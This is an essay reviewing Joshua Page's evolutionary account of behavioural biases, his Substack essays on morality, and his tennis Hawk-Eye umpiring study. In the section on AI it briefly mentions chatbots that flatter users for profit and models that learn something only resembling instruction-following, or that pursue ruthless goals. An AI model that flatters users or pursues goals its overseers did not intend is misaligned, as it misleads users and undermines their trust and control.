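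The spacing of the levels determines the shape of the value curve. With eight levels in the middle, satisfaction rises by one level over the first 40 points of payoff, by eight over the next 20 and by one over the last 40. The curve is therefore S-shaped, and 16 times as steep in the middle as at either end. Its centre, at 50, acts as the reference point, and the curve flattens in both directions from there, as in prospect theory.

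Rayo and Becker derived a more extreme version, in which satisfaction changes only around the reference point. They compared evolution to an employer designing a bonus scheme, since both can reward the results of a person's actions but cannot choose the actions. The reward guides the person best if it changes sharply where the results are most informative.

The curve also has to move when circumstances change. Suppose the person's life improves, so that 80% of payoffs now fall between 70 and 90. On the old curve, everything above 60 sits on the top level, so nearly all her options feel equally wonderful and she can't choose sensibly between them. To make useful distinctions again, she needs eight levels between 70 and 90. The same payoff of 74 then drops from the top level to the third from the bottom.

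On Behavioral Grooves, Page explained that happiness fades because satisfaction keeps people motivated by directing them towards future goals. Once they reach one, they move on to the next. Psychologists call this pattern the hedonic treadmill.

The mechanism has direct experimental support. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin varied how often volunteers saw different payoffs. The volunteers' willingness to take risks responded more to frequent payoffs, as it should if people perceive common payoffs more precisely.

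However, the derivation doesn't explain all of prospect theory. Loss aversion needs a separate explanation because the curve in the example is symmetric. Falling from 50 to 45 takes away two levels, and rising from 50 to 55 adds two. The model also describes how people tell payoffs apart, so it explains attitudes to gambles only if people judge a gamble by averaging the satisfaction its outcomes would bring.

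A larger gap concerns which payoffs set the reference point. In Page's work on education, pupils took it from their parents' diplomas, while in the anagram experiment the wording set it. Without a rule that predicts the reference point, a researcher can observe the behaviour and then pick whichever one fits. Dean, Enke and colleagues have developed a theory that predicts when the reference point will come from the status quo, expected outcomes, memories of similar situations or the other options on offer.

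### Overconfidence

Overconfidence leads people to take on tasks they can't do and start contests they can't win. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel proposed that it also has a social benefit, because people who believe their own exaggerations have nothing to hide and so are more convincing.

Soldà, Ke, von Hippel and Page (2021) looked for such a benefit in *Absolute vs. Relative Success*. Pairs of students earned a prize together and then bargained over an unequal split. The researchers gave them an unreliable signal about who had contributed more, so that some became more confident than others partly by chance. High confidence helped people earn more than their partners, but they earned less money overall.

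An invented example shows how both can be true. Two partners could split $100 equally, but one insists on 60%, and the dispute shrinks the total to $80. She gets $48, which is more than her partner's $32 but less than the $50 she would have had from an equal split.

Soldà and colleagues concluded that overconfidence creates an inefficient equilibrium, in which people gain relative to their partners but the pair as a whole loses. This fits the book's claim that the bias has a function, but weakens the suggestion that it is a good solution for the people who have it. It is also unclear whether overconfidence would evolve this way. Beating one's partner is valuable when a small group competes for a single mate or job, but in a large population where most pairs split the prize equally, the woman with $48 has done worse than almost everyone. The experiment therefore identifies a benefit of confidence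 but doesn't establish that overconfidence exists because of it.

### Reception and objections

The book's endorsers praise it, as is normal for endorsements, though the economist Ken Binmore adds on the publisher's page that "future research will doubtless undermine some of the claims" made by both traditional and behavioural economists. David Hirshleifer, a finance professor, welcomes the evolutionary approach partly because so many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. He thinks behavioural economists have often treated psychological mechanisms as arbitrary and ignored the problems they evolved to solve.

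Jason Collins, a behavioural economist at the University of Technology Sydney, gave a fuller assessment of the book in the *Economic Record*. Collins (2024) focuses on Page's two definitions of rationality and his case that biases are adaptive, meaning that they serve the ends for which evolution selected them. Collins finds the approach well illustrated and insightful, and recommends the book as an excellent introduction to research on how economic preferences evolved. His main reservation is that the proposed models need more research and testing.

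Collins is a sympathetic reader who publishes largely on economics and evolutionary biology, and who wrote a 2019 paper with Page on why the heritability of fertility makes it unlikely that world population will soon stabilise. The praise may therefore partly reflect shared interests, but the reservation is harder to dismiss.

A later essay by Collins, *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026), shows more clearly why testing is needed. It responds to *Kluge* (2008), in which the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the mind is a clumsy patchwork because evolution can only modify what already exists. Like a climber who only walks uphill, evolution may end up on a minor peak, unable to cross the valley to a higher one. Collins replies that an apparent flaw could be a clumsy workaround of this kind, an adaptation, a drawback that comes with some other benefit, or a once useful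 strategy that fails in modern conditions. In Collins's view, Marcus is too quick to call an error a workaround. Page runs the opposite risk, of finding a benefit in a behaviour and too readily concluding that it is an adaptation.

Collins mentions the much-discussed idea that men may overestimate how interested potential partners are in them. The adaptive explanation is that missing an opportunity is worse than being rejected. If it is nine times as bad, a man does best to approach whenever his chance of success is above 10%. But a man who correctly judged his chance to be 15% would also approach. The imbalance justifies approaching when the chance is low, but it doesn't by itself explain why he would overestimate that chance.

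Critics have long complained that adaptive explanations are easy to invent and hard to test. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, the psychologists Bowers and Davis make this complaint about related theories in which the mind uses evidence almost optimally. They argue that researchers can adjust these models in so many ways that no result could prove them wrong. The reference-point model also has adjustable parts, including the number of levels, the range of payoffs and the quantity that evolution minimises.

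Page himself raised this objection in an interview with the evolutionary psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who conceded that colleagues sometimes accept dodgy explanations on flimsy evidence, but called this a problem with specific claims and papers. The book's own defence is that it states the optimisation problem explicitly. In the example above, the number of levels, the distribution of payoffs and the goal determine where the levels lie. An experimenter can then change the distribution and see whether choices change as predicted, as Frydman and Jin did. This defence works well for reference points but much less well for overconfidence, because that result depends on what our ancestors competed for and against how many rivals, and no experiment can vary that.

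Even a well-tested adaptation may harm people now. A strong appetite for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, but it contributes to obesity and tooth decay when sweet food is cheap. Page's framework partly addresses this problem, because some evolved tendencies are rules for adjusting to new conditions. For example, a reference point that shifts with the payoffs a person encounters can work in a modern city as well as on the savannah. A fixed appetite does not adjust in this way, so each bias has to be checked separately against present conditions.

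A behaviour can also help people reproduce without serving their own goals. The hedonic treadmill may have kept our ancestors striving and so helped them leave more descendants, but it doesn't help someone who would rather be content. Evolution can explain why satisfaction fades, but that explanation doesn't settle whether people would be better off if it lasted. The question of what behavioural economists should count as good for a person, which Page raised in his 2016 column, therefore remains open.

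### Kahneman, Gigerenzer and policy

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that mental shortcuts are often useful, but they studied the cases where shortcuts fail, as judged by logic, probability theory and the standard model of choice. Page questions whether these are the right standards. Collins similarly argued in an essay for Works in Progress that the long list of supposed biases amounts to "200 deviations from the wrong model".

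The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer also defends shortcuts, but with a different theory. Collins (2018), in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*, describes how Gigerenzer divides the field into four approaches: unlimited rationality, optimisation under constraints, cognitive illusions (which includes Kahneman's work), and ecological rationality, which judges a shortcut by how well it suits its environment. Gigerenzer favours the last, while Page's treatment of reference points is optimisation under constraints. Gigerenzer has objected that optimisation under constraints can require even more calculation than the textbook model, because a person must also work out when to stop thinking. An evolutionary account avoids this problem if natural selection has already found the solution, because the person then only needs to follow her feelings.

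Page's view implies that officials should find out what a bias does for people before they try to remove it. For example, teaching one overconfident negotiator to judge her contribution accurately might only help her opponent, whereas teaching both, or changing the rules so that disputes cost less, could leave both better off.

Officials can still use a list of biases without a theory behind it. The Works in Progress essay points out that astronomers made workable predictions for more than a millennium using Ptolemy's model, which wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Similarly, enrolling workers in a pension by default may raise saving whether their inertia is a flaw or a sensible way to avoid paperwork, but the reason for it affects whether they benefit. A worker who saves little because she is paying off an expensive loan would do better to clear the debt first, and a default that relies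 on her inertia could leave her poorer.

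## What does he write on Substack, and what has he said and found about AI?

In the newsletter *Optimally Irrational*, Page asks what problems people's beliefs, politics and morality solve, as he did with biases. He describes this outlook as naturalistic. He wants to explain human affairs as part of nature, without "skyhooks", his term for principles not grounded in how the world works.

By early March 2026 Page had published 89 issues of his newsletter, which ranked 146th on Substack's chart of free science publications and 201st on the paid one. He probably started it between late 2022 and mid-2024, since 89 issues would take about 20 months at one a week, or almost three and a half years at his roughly fortnightly pace in early 2026. In July 2026 he thanked readers for making its audience so large.

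Between July and September 2025 Page wrote mostly about politics, including why science disrupts it and why people who share one political opinion tend to share others, a grouping he considers somewhat arbitrary. He called fantasies about political violence an evolutionary mismatch, a category that also includes the appetite for sugar. In late November he began announcing a series of essays on morality, which became the newsletter's main subject until April 2026.

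### Morality as a social contract

Page began by rejecting the idea that objective moral truths exist "out there". He wrote that secular philosophers who want such truths have to derive an unconditional "ought" from pure "is", but facts alone don't tell anyone what to do. A conditional "ought" is easier to justify. "If you want your neighbour to lend you tools again, return the ones you borrowed" follows from facts about neighbours, but it gives no reason to someone who never needs to borrow anything.

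Page took his alternative from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who saw moral systems as conventions that foster cooperation, and moral emotions as guides to those conventions. Later in December 2025 he defended morality as respect for a social contract. He added that these conventions aren't arbitrary, because the structure of conflict and cooperation in a society limits which ones can work. A village can choose to drive on the left or the right, but it can't last long if anyone may take anyone else's harvest, because nobody would plant. So Page can hold that morality is relative to a society without accepting that any set of rules will do. He acknowledged that relativism is common among the public but unpopular among philosophers.

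This account depends on self-interested people having reason to cooperate. In March 2026, Page called the finding that they often have such reason one of game theory's most important insights. Suppose two farmers can help each other at harvest. Each gains 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gains 0 and the other gains 5. In a single season, each farmer gains more by not helping, whatever the other does.

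Now suppose the farmers have a probability *d* of meeting again after each season, and each helps until the other shirks, then never helps again. Helping every time is worth 3/(1 − *d*) on average. Shirking brings 5 now and 1 in each later season, for an average total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Helping is at least as good as shirking when *d* is 0.5 or more, so cooperation is then an equilibrium.

Mutual shirking remains an equilibrium, because neither farmer gains by being the only one to help. So game theory explains how cooperation can last but doesn't guarantee that it will start. The farmers also need to expect help from each other, and a convention can create that expectation.

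In February 2026 Page used game theory to criticise Immanuel Kant, who held that people should follow only rules they could want everyone to follow. A Kantian farmer would help her neighbour even in a single season, since both do better if both help. But her decision doesn't make her neighbour help, and if he shirks she gets nothing.

Cooperation also creates the problem of how to divide the gains. Page described fairness as society's solution, and in April 2026 he offered a way to settle the debate between utilitarians and egalitarians. In a simple case of their disagreement, Ann and Ben have earned $90 together, and each dollar adds two units to Ann's well-being but only one to Ben's. A utilitarian, who wants the highest total well-being, gives Ann all $90, for 180 units. An egalitarian who wants them equally well off gives Ann $30 and Ben $60, so each has 60 units and the total is 120.

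If fairness exists to sustain cooperation, the utilitarian split fails here, because it leaves Ben with nothing and no reason to work with Ann again. But on this view, Ben is protected only because Ann needs him. Future generations, animals and people with little to offer or withhold are not protected unless people with bargaining power care about them.

Oppressive conventions are a related difficulty. Slavery was stable in many societies, and abolitionists broke the social contract of their time. Page could reply that a society without slavery has a better contract, but he would then need a standard for comparing contracts that doesn't come from the existing one. More cooperation is an obvious candidate. Someone who profits from slavery could still ask why he should want more cooperation, and a theory with no unconditional "ought" can't show that he must.

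### From robots to general intelligence

In October 2017, long before Page wrote these essays, the Economic Society of Australia asked its panel of economists, including him, about robots, AI and work. Page was uncertain whether robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in Australia if labour-market institutions and job training stayed the same. He expected demand for some workers' skills to fall, but thought simpler tasks could also make it easier for people to move into new jobs.

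He strongly agreed that the benefits would be large enough to compensate workers who lost wages, and suggested doing so through early retirement or welfare payments. For example, if automation earns some people $100 million and costs others $30 million, the winners could repay every loss and keep $70 million, but the market doesn't require them to. Page acknowledged this, warning that this "win-win scenario has often failed to eventuate in the past".

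In an October 2025 essay, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, will probably need a general goal, which raises the question of which one. The rational-choice model offers some support for this claim. A system that does many kinds of work has to trade speed against accuracy and one request against another. If it makes these trade-offs consistently, an observer can describe it as pursuing a single goal. But that describes only its behaviour, and doesn't mean that anyone gave it such a goal or that it represents one internally.

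Judging by current AI models, a system can be very capable without its developers first settling on an ultimate goal. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already write software and prove theorems on request. A contributor to *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover…*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers have spent an enormous amount of computing power training these models to follow instructions, and finds it hard to imagine one reasoning its way out of having that as its top-level goal.

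The general goal could therefore be to follow instructions, with people supplying the specific goals. This answers part of Page's question but leaves open whose instructions should count when they conflict. The same contributor also warns that a model might learn something that only resembles following instructions, or might follow them with consequences nobody intended.

Page's claim applies more directly to "brain-like" AGI, the subject of another forum post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Its author considers this design profoundly different from language models. The post describes it as roughly a reinforcement-learning agent, a system that learns to choose actions that earn reward. One part of the agent picks actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. Its designers must decide what earns reward, so they face something close to Page's question from the start.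 Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so the practical difference is smaller than the contrast suggests.

In another October 2025 essay, on democracy, Page warned that AI may strengthen autocrats. There are good reasons to worry about this, because rulers have often had to share power when they needed ordinary people as soldiers and skilled workers, and automation could reduce both needs. Autocrats have also tended to handle information badly, and AI could help them do it better. The warning fits his view of morality as a contract, since people who have nothing the ruler needs have little bargaining power. It is less clear that autocrats would benefit more than their opponents, because elected governments and citizens can use AI too.

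In November 2025 Page remarked that companies may profit from AI that flatters its users. People may prefer a chatbot that praises their ideas and keep paying for it. In his bargaining experiment with Soldà, Ke and von Hippel, the more confident people earned less money overall. The experiment didn't involve AI, but chatbots might cause similar losses if they made both sides of a negotiation surer of their case.

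### Umpires under Hawk-Eye

Page has stronger evidence on the narrower question of how people change their decisions when a machine can overrule them. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024), he and David Almog, Romain Gauriot and Daniel Martin studied professional tennis. In March 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge umpires' calls. After a challenge, the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system showed on a large screen where the ball had landed, and its verdict replaced the umpires' call. Players had two or three challenges a set and lost one only when the umpires had been right.

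Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure mistakes in both periods against the same standard. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of a ball's width. The data covered 698 men's matches, 109 without challenges and 589 with them.

Hawk-Eye didn't record the umpires' calls, so the researchers reconstructed them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out but won the point, the umpires must have called it in. They also used records of challenges to recover the original calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. The researchers checked video of 144 challenges and found that they had matched 136 to the correct point.

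Umpires called the closest balls in more often once players could challenge their calls. Among balls that landed within 20 mm of the line on either side, the share called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%, after adjusting for differences between shots and matches. The error rate on balls up to 20 mm out rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. It fell by 4.1 points on balls up to 20 mm in and by 7.7 points on those 20 to 40 mm in.

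Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after each kind of mistake. If umpires call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the correction normally settles the point. A wrong "out" call interrupts the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players can dispute that decision too. An umpire who wants to avoid that argument has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

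Let *p* be the umpire's estimate of the chance that the ball was in, and let *c*<sub>in</sub> and *c*<sub>out</sub> be how much he minds a wrong "in" call and a wrong "out" call. His best choice is to call the ball in when *p* exceeds *c*<sub>in</sub>/(*c*<sub>in</sub> + *c*<sub>out</sub>). If he minds both mistakes equally, he needs to think the ball was more likely in than out. If he minds a wrong "out" call twice as much, a chance above one in three is enough.

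Almog and colleagues have revised their estimate of how much umpires' priorities changed. In the abstract of the February 2024 version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, they reported that umpires cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. In a February 2025 revision, they put the increase at 37%, which would lower the threshold in the example from 50% to about 42%. The November 2026 abstract gives no such figure. That version's main estimates describe the calls themselves, so they depend less on a particular model of how umpires think.

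Almog and colleagues have also become more cautious about umpires' overall accuracy. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reported that umpires' mistake rate had dropped by 8%. The 2026 version of their paper reports a similar fall of 1.1 percentage points for balls within 100 mm of the line, but it isn't statistically significant. They now conclude only that they have no evidence that umpires became less accurate, which might have happened if umpires had relied on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes.

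The change also varied by type of shot. On balls within 100 mm of the line, mistakes fell by 2.3 points for shots other than serves, a result significant only at the 10% level, and hardly changed for serves. On serves within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 points, or 22.9%. The researchers suggest that umpires can judge slower shots better by paying more attention, but that a serve at 150 km/h leaves less room for improvement.

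The main weakness is that tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random, and almost all the matches without challenges came earlier. The researchers summarised the shift by subtracting the average change in mistakes on balls up to 40 mm in from the change on balls up to 20 mm out, which gave a difference of 14.5 percentage points. When they compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the difference fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant, partly because far fewer matches remained.

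Comparisons within matches avoid this problem and support the explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, umpires became more likely to call later close balls in, and after it overturned an "in" call, they became less likely to. In one analysis, each overturned "out" call moved later decisions by 8.9 points more than each overturned "in" call, which fits the idea that umpires particularly dislike wrongly stopping play. But the estimate of this difference was less precise when the researchers allowed the effect to vary with the number of earlier reversals. Players also choose which calls to challenge, so these results are only suggestive.

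The change in umpires' behaviour also affects how much the technology is worth. For every 100 balls within 100 mm of the line, the unadjusted figures were:

| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With challenges, before correction | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With challenges, after correction | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Challenges corrected only 3.45 of the 12.46 initial mistakes, because players didn't challenge most of them. If umpires had behaved as before and players had caught the same share of each kind of mistake, 10.20 mistakes would have remained instead of 9.02. An organiser who accounts for the change in umpires' behaviour can therefore justify spending about 32% more on the system than one who ignores it, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing.

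The conclusion reverses if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, because umpires now make more of the wrong "in" calls. Outside tennis, one error may be much more harmful than the other. Almog gave Kellogg Insight the example of a bail judge who releases fewer defendants because an algorithm might overrule a release. The tennis data can't show how large that effect would be, because Hawk-Eye is almost always right, whereas a judge could reasonably dispute a prediction about a defendant. The study also can't distinguish how umpires respond to being overruled by a machine from how they respond to being overruled at all.

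Almog and colleagues cite some later support from baseball. In two 2026 studies of Major League Baseball's new challenge system for balls and strikes, umpires also adjusted their close calls. Some tennis tournaments no longer have a human call for the machine to correct. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error…* (2025). During a fourth-round match that year, someone switched the system off by mistake for three points, and it missed a shot that had clearly landed out.
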